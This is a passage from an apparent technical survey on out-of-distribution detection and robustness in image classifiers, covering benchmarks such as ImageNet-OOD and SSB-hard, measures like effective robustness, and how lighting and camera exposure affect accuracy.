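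Hsu and colleagues conclude that new categories alone are the hardest to detect, followed by new styles alone, and that the combination is the easiest. DeConf-C clearly separates the first two, scoring 69.8% on new categories (real-B) and 84.5% on a new style (sketch-A). The baseline scores nearly the same on both, 75.1% and 75.5%, though the gap is about four points when the new style is infographics or quickdraw. The relative difficulty of new categories and new styles therefore depends a good deal on the detector.

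DeConf-C beats the baseline by 7 to 18 points wherever the style changed, but loses to it by 5 points in the one row where only the categories changed. Most of the new method's gain therefore came from being better at detecting drawings.

The experiment has no common scale for comparing the sizes of the two shifts. A line drawing on a white background is a drastic visual change, while a photograph of an unfamiliar object may be a small one. The detection scores also don't show how many of the sketches the classifier would have named correctly, which matters when deciding whether to flag them.

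### ImageNet-OOD: new categories, same kind of photograph

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD in 2023 to change the categories while keeping the appearance of the images the same as far as possible. The familiar categories are the 1,000 in ImageNet, and the new ones come from the larger ImageNet-21K, whose makers gathered pictures by the same procedure.

1. Remove the 1,000 familiar categories and every broader or narrower term. "Frozen dessert" goes because "ice cream" is familiar.
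2. Remove everything under "organism". The word hierarchy behind ImageNet sorts living things inconsistently, and doesn't place "cattle" under "herbivore", for example.
3. Remove categories that would count as familiar if the classifier had learned a broader rule, like the cat shown to a dog-versus-vehicle classifier.
4. Compare what is left with the familiar categories by eye, and drop any that people can't tell apart.

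Comparing the 5,074 remaining candidates with all 1,000 familiar categories would have taken about five million comparisons, so the team compared only the 13,831 pairs that share a direct parent in the hierarchy. Choosing the categories took 20 hours, and a final check for mislabelled pictures took six more. The finished dataset has 31,807 pictures in 637 categories. It contains no animals or plants, so it doesn't test how detectors handle an unfamiliar bird.

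The team then ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. On OpenImage-O, an earlier benchmark with pictures from a different source, the baseline had an AUROC of 84.6%, ViM 88.9% and ASH-B, which discards the smaller features, 90.1%. On ImageNet-OOD, the same three scored 79.8%, 79.8% and 79.5%, and no detector beat the baseline by as much as one point. Yang and colleagues looked at individual pictures and found that ViM tends to flag pictures that resemble textures, and ASH-B pictures that contain text. A benchmark with more such pictures would give both detectors higher scores for reasons other than noticing new categories.

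To compare the two kinds of shift on one scale, they added ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet categories. They measured each picture's distance from the most similar ImageNet picture, using features from a separate network trained on other photographs without labels. They then sorted each dataset into 100 groups by distance, calculated each group's AUROC against ordinary ImageNet, and fitted a straight line of AUROC against distance for each dataset.

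For Energy, the 95% confidence interval for the start of the line was 85% to 87% on ImageNet-R and about 76% to 78% on ImageNet-OOD. The intervals were also separate for ViM and ReAct, but they overlapped for the maximum softmax probability. So at equal distance, the newer detectors flagged a rendition of a familiar object more readily than a photograph of a new one. This result depends on the network used to measure distance. If its features register style more weakly than the classifier's do, groups that are equally distant by its measure are not equally distant for the classifier.

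A photograph of an ostrich shows the same effect without a second network. The classifier labelled the original correctly with almost 100% confidence, and Energy, ViM and ReAct all ranked it as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. After Yang and colleagues zoomed in, the classifier still labelled it an ostrich with 98% confidence, but Energy ranked it above only 83.7% of ImageNet-OOD, ViM above 61.6% and ReAct above 61.4%. One picture is weak evidence, but it shows how a detector can respond to a change that doesn't alter the classifier's label.

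They also ran the detectors on networks with random, untrained weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so the detectors should not favour any kind of picture, and AUROC should be about 50%. It was for ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors scored blurred pictures as less familiar than ordinary ones, and scored noisy pictures and, often, those from ImageNet-R as more familiar. Some of the sensitivity to appearance apparently exists before any training.

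In use, this sensitivity discards good answers. Suppose an operator sets the threshold so that the detector rejects 75% of ImageNet-OOD. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified pictures that it then rejects too. (ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet pictures with artificial blur, noise and other damage.)

| Detector | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 18.0 | 41.9 | 53.6 |
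| Max-Logit | 17.8 | 58.7 | 65.6 |
| Energy | 19.3 | 61.2 | 67.4 |
| ReAct | 27.1 | 68.0 | 73.5 |
| ViM | 22.2 | 68.8 | 85.3 |

Max-Logit's results also show why the two aims need separate scores. On ImageNet-OOD, it is slightly better than the baseline at new-class detection (80.5% against 79.8%) but worse at failure detection (84.1% against 86.9%), although both aims involve flagging new categories. Yang and colleagues traced the difference to ordinary ImageNet pictures that the classifier had got wrong, which Max-Logit ranks as more familiar than the baseline does. That is correct for new-class detection, since the pictures belong to familiar categories, but it makes the classifier's errors harder to catch.

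### The wrong question

Li and colleagues (2025) argue that better formulas won't solve the problem. Feature-based detectors test whether a picture's features are far from those of the training pictures. Detectors based on category scores test whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose. Neither tests whether the picture shows a new category, so both can miss new categories and flag familiar ones.

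In one experiment, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks classified them with 95% accuracy. When it was then tested on dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, because its training had not required it to distinguish the two. The Mahalanobis detector scored 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Classifiers can also be uncertain about familiar categories. Many ordinary ImageNet pictures contain several objects, so the classifier is rightly unsure which one to name. Detectors based on category scores could separate these pictures from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

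The same argument applies to appearance. Dusk lighting can move a truck's features away from those of daytime trucks, or lower the classifier's confidence, and a detector that measures that distance or confidence will respond even though the category is familiar.

One popular remedy is to show the network unfamiliar pictures during training. In outlier exposure, the developer adds a collection of other pictures and penalises the network unless it spreads its probability evenly over the labels. The quantity to minimise is

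L = (average error on familiar pictures) + α × (average distance from an even spread on the others),

where the error is the usual cross-entropy and α sets the weight of the second part. With ten categories, the target for every added picture is 10% per label.

Li and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, using α = 0.5. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the six unfamiliar datasets, though not on MNIST's digits, which look nothing like the added pictures. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary test pictures, and by over 10% on pictures of familiar categories with a changed appearance. These changed pictures came from two other photograph collections with the same categories and from CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of artificial damage. Li and colleagues attribute this to the training, which they say teaches the network to be uncertain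 over a very wide range of inputs. A benchmark that measures only the detection of new categories would record this method as an improvement without showing the loss of accuracy.

### Three other ways to set the test

The Semantic Shift Benchmark, which Vaze and colleagues introduced in 2022, groups new categories by how much they differ from the familiar ones. For ImageNet, it takes new categories from ImageNet-21K and sorts them into easy and hard sets by their distance from the familiar categories in the word hierarchy. The hard set, SSB-hard, is now part of OpenOOD, a standard suite for comparing detectors. Like ImageNet-OOD, SSB-hard uses new pictures from the same family of datasets as the familiar ones, which limits the change in appearance between them.

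A detector's score depends heavily on how close the new categories are to the training categories. In *ClusterMine*, Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025) report a detector with an AUROC of 96.3% on iNaturalist, a set of plant photographs, but only 76.3% on SSB-hard, where the new categories are closer.

Full-spectrum detection instead changes which images the test counts as familiar. Jingkang Yang, Kaiyang Zhou and Ziwei Liu argued in 2023 that a model should generalise to changes in appearance, so a benchmark should count pictures of known classes as familiar even when their appearance has changed. A detector then has to rank a damaged or redrawn picture of a truck as more familiar than a clean photograph of something new. This adds the cases in the middle rows of the first table back into new-class detection.

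SOOD-ImageNet, from 2024, has about 1.6 million pictures in 56 broad classes. The training pictures show some subtypes of each class and the test pictures show others. Because the test pictures still belong to the 56 classes, accuracy is the natural measure, and declining to answer counts as a failure. SOOD-ImageNet calls this semantic shift, but it is non-semantic under Hsu and colleagues' definition because the labels haven't changed. A system might therefore have to flag an unfamiliar species of elephant as new in the Semantic Shift Benchmark but label it "elephant" in SOOD-ImageNet.

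### Recent full-spectrum scores

Guglielmo and Masana tested about twenty detectors under the full-spectrum rule in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). Their method, RAS, keeps the rank order of a picture's features but replaces the values with those of a typical training picture. The table shows AUROC in percent for a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet. The first two columns of figures are averages over the same five sets of unfamiliar pictures. The baseline's standard score comes from *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026), and the other figures are Guglielmo and Masana's.

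| Detector | Standard | Full-spectrum | Full-spectrum, SSB-hard only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 81.6 | 67.7 | 56.7 |
| Energy | 84.0 | 66.7 | 52.9 |
| ReAct | 87.2 | 73.6 | 55.3 |
| ASH-S | 89.7 | 76.3 | 54.7 |
| RAS | 86.6 | 70.3 | 51.5 |

Each of these detectors scores 13 to 17 points lower when changed pictures count as familiar. Some newer ones still beat the baseline on average, a better result than Yang and colleagues' experiments would suggest. Their lead comes from the easier sets. On SSB-hard, where the new categories resemble the old ones, all five detectors score close to chance, and the baseline scores highest among them. The highest SSB-hard score in the whole comparison was 61.3%, from a detector called GradNorm.

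Detectors built on CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text, do considerably better. Adaloglou and colleagues compare each picture with two lists of names, one for things in the training pictures and one for other things, and use the share of the total similarity that goes to the first list:

S(x) = Σ_familiar exp(h·z/τ) / (Σ_familiar exp(h·z/τ) + Σ_other exp(h·z/τ)).

Here h is CLIP's list of numbers for the picture, z is its list for a name, and τ is a constant that controls how much the best matches outweigh the rest. Their method, ClusterMine, finds the familiar names automatically. It groups the training pictures by visual similarity, matches each picture to one of about 79,000 dictionary words, and gives each group the word that most of its members received.

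With a large CLIP model, this reached 91.5% on ImageNet-OOD, where the convolutional networks of 2023 had averaged about 80%. Its average over six sets of new categories was 94.6% with ordinary ImageNet as the familiar set. The average fell to 92.5% when sketches replaced the ordinary pictures, 90.8% with ImageNet-R, 88.9% with ImageNet-C, and 86.8% with ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because earlier classifiers got them wrong. These losses of 2 to 8 points are much smaller than those in the table, though the unfamiliar sets differ and the changed pictures here replace the ordinary ones instead of being added to them.

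Part of the improvement probably comes from the score, because comparing a picture with names outside the list of familiar things is closer to what Li and colleagues want a detector to do. A sketch of a truck can still match "truck" better than any of the other words. Another part comes from the model's training data. Li and colleagues noticed that scores on ImageNet-OOD rise sharply for networks whose earlier training included ImageNet-21K, from which the benchmark's pictures were taken. CLIP was trained on captioned web pictures covering a vast range of objects and styles, so a category that counts as "new" because it is missing from the list was often in CLIP's training data.

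### Should a detector flag a changed appearance?

Mondal and colleagues think a detector should flag changes in appearance. They write that a change of style or damage to the picture can also lead to unpredictable results, and that detecting all such shifts is important because it lets a system alert its users or adapt. They therefore test their detector on changed appearance as well as on new categories. The case for flagging changed appearance is strongest where an unnoticed error would have serious consequences and someone is available to check the flagged picture.

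Li and colleagues disagree, arguing that many users would rather have a model that copes with a noisy picture or a scan from another hospital than one that only reports the difference. They add that designers build networks to give the same output despite harmless changes, so using that output to detect such changes works against the design. The better the network generalises, the weaker the signal should be. Adaloglou and colleagues agree that an ideal detector would respond to new categories and ignore changes of appearance.

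Much of the disagreement depends on how accurate the classifier is under the new conditions. Suppose it is given 1,000 pictures of familiar vehicles at dusk. If it names 900 correctly, flagging them all discards 900 right answers to avoid 100 wrong ones. If it names 300 correctly, flagging them all discards 300 right answers to avoid 700 wrong ones, which many operators would accept. An operator can't tell from a detector's AUROC which of these situations applies.

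In principle, failure detection avoids the choice by flagging only the dusk pictures that the classifier gets wrong, but the scores are modest. When Yang and colleagues mixed ImageNet-R with ImageNet-OOD and counted only the renditions that the classifier named correctly as pictures to accept, the maximum softmax probability scored 76.1%, ViM 67.1% and ReAct 47.9%.

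## How a loss of accuracy is measured and what is inferred from it

Whether an operator should flag trucks at dusk depends largely on how much accuracy the classifier loses in that light. Researchers express this loss in several ways, which can rank classifiers differently.

Suppose someone photographs 1,000 objects twice, at noon and at dusk, without moving anything. The classifier learned from daytime pictures, so its noon score is its in-distribution accuracy. These are its invented results:

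| | Right at dusk | Wrong at dusk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at noon | 650 | 200 | 850 |
| Wrong at noon | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| Total | 680 | 320 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is 85% at noon and 68% at dusk, a loss of 17 percentage points. The relative loss is 17/85, or 20%. The error rate rises from 15% to 32%, a ratio of about 2.1. Of the 1,000 objects, 200 are classified correctly only at noon and 30 only at dusk, so the outcome changes for 230 objects, or 23%.

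The 17-point loss is a net figure, the 20% of answers that turned wrong minus the 3% that turned right. Some answers were probably so borderline that any small change could flip them, which explains the 30 new correct answers better than dusk making those objects easier to recognise. If so, some of the 200 new errors may have the same cause. A second set of photographs taken at noon would show how many answers change without any shift.

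Pairing the pictures also makes the estimate more precise. The standard error of the loss is √(230 − 170²/1,000)/1,000, or about 1.4 points. With different objects at noon and at dusk, it would be about 1.9 points.

A second classifier that falls from 95% to 80% loses fewer points than the first (15 against 17) and a smaller share of its accuracy (16% against 20%), but its error rate quadruples, from 5% to 20%. A ratio of error rates makes accurate classifiers look fragile because they start with few errors.

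### Correcting for guessing

On a test with two possible answers, random guessing gets half of them right. Suppose a classifier recognises a share k of the pictures and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2a − 1. If accuracy falls from 85% to 68%, k falls from 70% to 36%. The drop in k is 34 points, twice the drop in accuracy, and the relative loss is 49% rather than 20%.

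If guessing succeeds with probability g, the formula becomes k = (a − g)/(1 − g). With 1,000 categories, the correction hardly matters. The formula assumes that guesses are spread evenly across the categories, which may not be true of a network. For example, if a network calls every dark picture a truck and three-quarters of them show trucks, it scores 75%. The two-choice formula then gives k = 0.5, which implies that the network knew half the answers.

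*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) uses a formula of the same form to compare the errors of people and networks. Here a is the observed agreement, meaning the share of pictures that two observers both get right or both get wrong, and g is the agreement expected by chance. The formula corrects for chance because two observers who are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of pictures, even if they never get the same picture wrong.

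### Effective robustness

Classifiers that do better on ordinary pictures usually do better on altered ones too, so a high score on pictures taken at dusk may only mean that the classifier is better overall. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second model still scores slightly higher under the shift, but it loses 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

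To separate robustness from general accuracy, they fit a line to standard models, meaning ones trained on ImageNet without any special measures against shift. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy beyond what that line predicts:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is in-distribution accuracy, acc₂ is accuracy under the shift, and β(x) is the accuracy under the shift predicted for a standard model with in-distribution accuracy x.

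The line is straight on a scale that stretches out the values near 0% and 100%. Taori and colleagues use the logit of accuracy a, ln(a/(1 − a)), the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Suppose that, according to the fitted line, a shift divides these odds by three. A model with 90% accuracy before the shift has odds of 9 to 1, so its predicted odds after the shift are 3 to 1, or 75% accuracy.

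| Model | In-distribution accuracy | Accuracy under shift | Accuracy loss | Line's prediction | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues' first | 80 | 75 | 5 | 57.1 | 17.9 |
| Taori and colleagues' second | 90 | 76 | 14 | 75.0 | 1.0 |
| The classifier at noon and dusk | 85 | 68 | 17 | 65.4 | 2.6 |
| A model on the line | 75 | 50 | 25 | 50.0 | 0 |

The classifier tested at noon and dusk loses more points of accuracy than the second model but has higher effective robustness, because the line predicts a larger loss for less accurate models.

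High effective robustness alone doesn't make a model useful. Taori and colleagues tested networks trained to withstand tiny, deliberately chosen pixel changes. On one set of video frames, these networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. But the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the changed frames than the same network without that training. The training had lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that the line predicted even lower accuracy on the changed frames. They therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy under shift that a training method produces.

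Some papers define effective robustness differently. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) divides accuracy under shift by in-distribution accuracy, which would give 0.80 for the classifier at noon and dusk.

### How well the line holds

The line fitted very closely in the early studies. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and measured the fit by R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. On CIFAR-10 pictures, R² was 0.990 for artificial fog and 0.940 for changed brightness. It was 0.975 for estimating the pose of computer-rendered objects under altered light and texture. Changing a model's size, or training it for longer or on more of the same data, moved it along the line but not off it.

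The same paper found exceptions. On tissue slides from a hospital not included in training, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50% to 95%. The task was to say whether a slide contained a tumour, so the worst models did no better than guessing. For animal photographs taken by automatic cameras in new places, R² was only 0.536 among models trained from scratch.

The line can also slope downwards, so that models with higher in-distribution accuracy have lower accuracy under shift. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reported such cases in several datasets. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to produce them.

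A likely cause is a shortcut that works only in the training conditions. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, cows usually appear on grass and camels on sand, so a model may learn to label any animal on grass as a cow. Relying more on grass would raise its ordinary score and lower its score on cows at the beach.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that an average can hide pictures on which models that are more accurate in familiar places tend to be less accurate in a new one. They trained 2,980 models on wildlife pictures from cameras in three places and tested them in a fourth. Across all 6,122 test pictures from the fourth place, the correlation between accuracy there and accuracy in the training places was 0.89. They then used an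 algorithm to search for pictures that would make this correlation as low as possible, and found a set of about 1,000 for which it was −0.77. This set included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the pictures left out included centred bobcats in daylight.

A search for a negative correlation may succeed by luck, so the search used some models and the final measurement used others. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the pictures that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. The size of the negatively correlated subsets varied a lot. In a chest X-ray dataset, 55,000 of the 71,433 test pictures gave a correlation of −0.60. When the shift was from photographs, paintings and cartoons to sketches, the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or below had only 250 of 3,929 pictures.

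*ConceptScope (2025)* gives some contrary evidence. It divided test pictures into groups by how common their setting was in training and compared 34 models trained on ImageNet. Models that did better in the most common settings also tended to do better in the rarest. The two results are compatible, because a group of pictures with rare settings can include some on which a shortcut fails and others that are merely unusual.

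Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) go further in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, arguing that the upward line is an artefact of benchmarks that leave out the harmful shifts. If so, a benchmark whose results closely fit that line may be a poor test for shortcuts.

### Flatter lines for lighting

A line can fit well and still be almost flat, so its slope has to be considered separately. Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, compared slopes for 23 changes of background, weather, lighting, style and other properties. For each ImageNet category, they taught the image generator Stable Diffusion a new "word" from the training pictures and used it in prompts such as "a photo of a … at dusk". They then plotted the accuracy of many ImageNet models on the changed pictures against their accuracy on plain generated ones.

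Lines for lighting were flatter than lines for background, and lines for attributes of the object, such as being red, fell in between. "Studio lighting" and "in the water" reduced accuracy by about the same amount on average, but the slope for water was steeper. Better ImageNet models were therefore also better at recognising objects in water, but their accuracy under studio lighting was much the same. With a hypothetical slope of 0.2, for example, a model that improves from 70% to 90% on plain pictures gains only 4 points on the changed ones, so its accuracy loss grows by 16 points.

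These slopes describe models available by 2023 and generated pictures, and the generator may alter more than the lighting. "Studio lighting", for example, could easily add a studio backdrop. Vendrow and colleagues also used CLIP to discard pictures that didn't clearly show the object and the intended change. This filter kept 92.6% of the plain pictures but only 61.1% of the night scenes, so the remaining night scenes were probably easier to recognise than a fair sample.

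### Average and worst-case loss

A model can have high average accuracy and still fail in one condition, such as under a particular lamp, so a tester can also report its accuracy in the worst condition.

A stricter measure scores each object by the condition in which the classifier does worst. Suppose a classifier recognises 90 of 100 mugs under each of five lamps. If it misses the same ten mugs each time, it recognises 90 mugs under every lamp. If it misses a different ten each time, it recognises only 50 under every lamp. In both cases, its average accuracy and its accuracy under the worst lamp are 90%. Taori and colleagues use this stricter measure in their video tests, scoring a classifier on the worst frame within ten frames of a chosen one.

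Worst-case accuracy can fall but never rise as the tester adds conditions, so it means little unless the number of conditions is also reported. A search for the worst picture also tends to find pictures that are mislabelled or unreadable, so a person should check them before anyone draws conclusions about the classifier.

### From a loss to a missing ability

Modas writes that a robust classifier should ideally learn the "concepts" that characterise a category, and so keep its predictions when a distortion leaves the meaning of a picture unchanged. It is tempting to reason backwards and conclude that a classifier that loses accuracy at dusk lacks semantic generalisation, the ability to recognise a category across such changes. The conclusion needs four premises:

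1. The category is unchanged.
2. The changed picture still contains enough information to identify the category.
3. Nothing else differs between the two tests.
4. A system that recognises the category would keep its accuracy.

Photographing the same mug again doesn't change its correct label, but when researchers collect or generate new pictures, the new labels may contain more mistakes than the old ones. If 5% of the labels in the changed set are wrong, a perfect classifier scores 95% and appears to lose 5 points. Researchers can check for this by having people confirm the labels. Taori and colleagues chose test sets that people had thoroughly reviewed, and Vendrow and colleagues asked five workers to inspect each sampled picture for both the object and the intended change.

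Even with correct labels, a picture may be too dark or distorted for anyone to recognise the object. Geirhos and colleagues point out that researchers can assume near-perfect human accuracy on ordinary pictures, but not on altered ones. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans? (2026)* compared human accuracy on altered and unaltered pictures. The difference was significant at the 1% level when contrast was reduced to 50% and when pictures were upside down, but not after a quarter turn. A tester should therefore show people the same pictures and recompute the loss without the ones they can't name. If people can't name 100 of the 1,000 objects at dusk, and all 100 are among the 200 new errors, the loss on the other 900 is (750 − 680)/900, or 7.8 points instead of 17.

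A loss of accuracy can come mostly from a difference between the tests other than the one being studied. When Vendrow and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass", an ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of the plates. Plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, but nearly all the generated plates were empty. When the generated plates resembled ImageNet's, the classifier recognised 90% of them. Putting those plates on grass lowered accuracy to 75%, while emptying them instead lowered it to 6%. Photographs of a real plate, with and without food, on a table and on grass, also pointed to the missing food as the cause.

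Researchers collected ImageNet-v2, a second test set, by imitating ImageNet's procedure. They tried to match the original in selection frequency, the share of workers who agree that a picture shows its category, but models scored 11.7 points lower on the new set. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains much of the drop, using an analogy to coins. Suppose one pile holds trick coins that always land heads, another holds fair coins, and each coin is flipped ten times. About one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time and seem to match the trick coins, though its chance of heads is still one half.

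Candidate pictures for ImageNet-v2 that scored well with a handful of workers had often done so by chance. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each picture, the workers selected pictures from the original ImageNet set 85.2% of the time on average, and those from ImageNet-v2 80.7% of the time. After they corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point loss of accuracy remained unexplained. So most of what had looked like a failure to generalise came from how the pictures were selected. The most direct way to avoid this problem is to photograph the same scene again and change only one condition, as a later recapture study does for lighting.

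The fourth premise faces the most serious philosophical objection. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) distinguishes competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object floating unsupported than at one resting on a surface. They apparently know that objects fall but have poor control of their hands. A classifier might likewise have learned what a truck is and still fail to recognise one at dusk for some peripheral reason.

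Firestone describes pictures with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. Many networks classified them as elephants, but networks trained on pictures whose texture did not indicate the category classified them as cats. Firestone concludes that the networks could have used shape all along, but that their training had never required it. The result is weaker evidence than the experiment with babies, since the different training produced a different network. It shows that networks of this design can learn to use shape, but not that the original ones had already learned the shape of a cat.

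*Deflating Deflationism (2025)*, which is about language models, states a general rule that a failure shows a system lacks a capacity only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the system having it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)*, a language model that can't answer in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the right answer. If an image classifier misclassifies trucks at dusk, a tester could check whether "truck" has the second-highest score, or brighten the pictures and run them again. If brightening restores most of the lost correct answers, the classifier had learned enough about trucks but needed its input at a certain brightness. Its behaviour would still lack semantic generalisation, since it fails at dusk without help, but it would be wrong to claim that it never learned what a truck looks like.

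People know what trucks are and still lose accuracy on low-contrast pictures, so a system that recognises a category can lose accuracy too. A more defensible premise is that such a system would lose no more than people do in a fair comparison. To make the comparison fair, Firestone suggests giving machines human limitations, giving people the machine's limitations, or adapting the task to each. Geirhos and colleagues showed people each picture for a fifth of a second and made them choose from 16 categories, which made their task more like a network's.

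### From no loss to an ability

The converse inference, from maintained accuracy to semantic generalisation, also requires that the tested conditions were rare or absent in training. The test on NORB's toys doesn't meet this requirement, because all the angles and lighting setups had also been in training.

This premise has become harder to defend as training sets have grown. *LAION-C* (2025) notes that older benchmarks, designed as shifts from ImageNet, have become less challenging for models trained on vast collections of web pictures. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that such collections may already contain the test conditions. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues gave their selected pictures to vision-language models, which take pictures and text together, the correlation between the two accuracies was positive on every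 image dataset. They do not treat this as evidence of robustness, partly because the models may have trained on these public datasets.

Accuracy can also stay the same when many individual outcomes change. If 100 of the 1,000 objects become misclassified at dusk and another 100 become correctly classified, the net loss is zero, although a fifth of the outcomes have changed.

It isn't clear how rare a condition has to be in the training data to count as unfamiliar. By Loh and Chan's count, low-light pictures make up about 0.02% of ImageNet's training set. A web collection of two billion pictures with the same share would contain about 400,000 of them, roughly a third of the size of the whole ImageNet training set, so a model trained on it would have plenty of examples to learn from. To show that the model can handle an unfamiliar condition, researchers would have to remove those pictures before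 training or test it on a condition that the collection lacks.

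## Changes in lighting

Apart from colour, the light in a scene can vary in direction and in intensity, the amount that falls on the objects. A stored pixel's value is 255 × e × w_c × L_c × R_c, where e is the camera's exposure and L_c is the light, which scales with intensity. If a lamp's power is halved and the exposure is doubled, the pixel value therefore stays the same.

A photographer can double the exposure by raising the ISO (the sensor's sensitivity), keeping the shutter open for longer or widening the aperture (the opening in the lens). Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) describe the side effects in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*: a higher ISO adds noise, a slower shutter blurs movement, and a wider aperture leaves less of the scene in focus.

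Changing the light's direction, by contrast, changes L_c by a different factor at each point. A matte surface receives light in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the direction of the lamp and a line perpendicular to the surface. If that angle is 30 degrees for one visible side of a white box and 60 degrees for another, the two sides receive 87% and 50% of the light they would get facing the lamp. Moving the lamp so that the angles swap makes one side darker and the other brighter, which no exposure setting can reproduce.

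### Editing, rendering and photographing

The cheapest way to vary the light is to edit finished pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet's validation pictures, each at five strengths. Two of the 15, brightness and contrast, stand in for lighting. The score for a network f is its total error over the five strengths, divided by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

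CE = Σ_s E_s(f) / Σ_s E_s(AlexNet).

ResNet-50's error rate was 57% of AlexNet's on pictures with edited brightness and 71% on pictures with edited contrast. On unedited pictures, it was 55% of AlexNet's (23.9% against 43.5%). Brightness edits therefore barely reduced ResNet-50's relative lead over AlexNet, while contrast edits reduced it more. These ratios don't measure how much accuracy either network lost.

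More recent models still lose some accuracy when lighting changes. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a large CLIP model and DINOv2, a network that Meta trained on 142 million unlabelled pictures. Brightness edits lowered their ImageNet accuracy by 3.6 and 3.3 points respectively, and contrast edits by 1.1 and 2.3. In *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), a CLIP model got 55.0% of ImageNet-C's brightness pictures right and 17.6% of its contrast pictures. Contrast edits did more harm than brightness edits only in the second test, probably because the strengths of the edits differed. A loss of accuracy under contrast edits is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how strong the edits were.

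This kind of edit also applies one rule to the whole image. It doesn't move shadows, and it can't recover detail that the camera didn't record.

Rendering a 3D scene makes it possible to change only the light, with shadows and reflections changing to match. For their training experiments, Zhu and colleagues moved a virtual camera through a simulated house and rendered 102,197 positions, each under a default light and nine other lighting environments. But a renderer only approximates real light and real sensors, and shortcuts in the approximation can affect results. *The Power of Light* (2026) tries to narrow this gap by computing indirect light, which bounces off other surfaces before it reaches the object. In one of its experiments with an object detector, the effect of brighter light depended on the camera position. Going from medium to high light lowered average precision from 65.6% to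 50.0% at one position and raised it from 72.5% to 75.8% at another.

Photographing real objects under controlled lamps, as the NORB team did with toys in 2004, captures physically accurate lighting, but it is slow and requires several objects for every category. Researchers often display or print existing pictures and photograph those instead, a method called recapture. A flat picture keeps the shadows of the original photograph wherever the laboratory's lamps are, so recapture can test changes in light intensity and exposure but barely tests changes in light direction.

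### How a camera absorbs a change of light

Most cameras set their exposure automatically. The camera measures the brightness of the frame and adjusts the shutter time, aperture or sensitivity until the brightness roughly matches a target. If the light falls to a tenth and the exposure rises tenfold, e × L_c stays the same, and the classifier receives nearly the same pixel values.

Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance*, measured this on a robot arm with two inexpensive cameras. Four control programs had learned from the same 50 demonstrations to put a green ball in a basket. Cowling ran each of them ten times in normal room light, at about 519 lux, and ten times at about 45 lux. They succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts in normal light and 19 of 40 in low light. (With so few attempts, the 95% interval for the change runs from −23 to +19 points.)

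The recordings suggest why so little changed. The light at the two camera positions fell more than tenfold, but the images darkened much less. On a scale from 0 to 255, the front camera's average brightness fell 3%, from 161.3 to 155.9, and the wrist camera's fell 19%. After undoing the brightening curve that cameras apply, Cowling estimates that the front camera's images registered only about 7% less light and the wrist camera's about 38% less.

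Both cameras were on automatic exposure, which most likely compensated for the low light, but Cowling didn't check this by repeating the test with the exposure locked. The programs never received dark pictures, so the result isn't evidence that they could handle them. The front camera's pictures were 47% more saturated in colour than the training recordings in normal light, but nearly matched their saturation in low light.

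Cowling recommends locking the exposure at its training value to measure the model's own robustness. Testing the camera and model together is more relevant to an operator who will leave the camera on automatic, but a good result may then be due to the camera.

Automatic exposure can lengthen the shutter time or raise the sensitivity only so far, and it applies one exposure to the whole frame. A camera that measures mostly the bright window behind a person will leave the person dark.

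### ImageNet-ES and ImageNet-ES-Diverse

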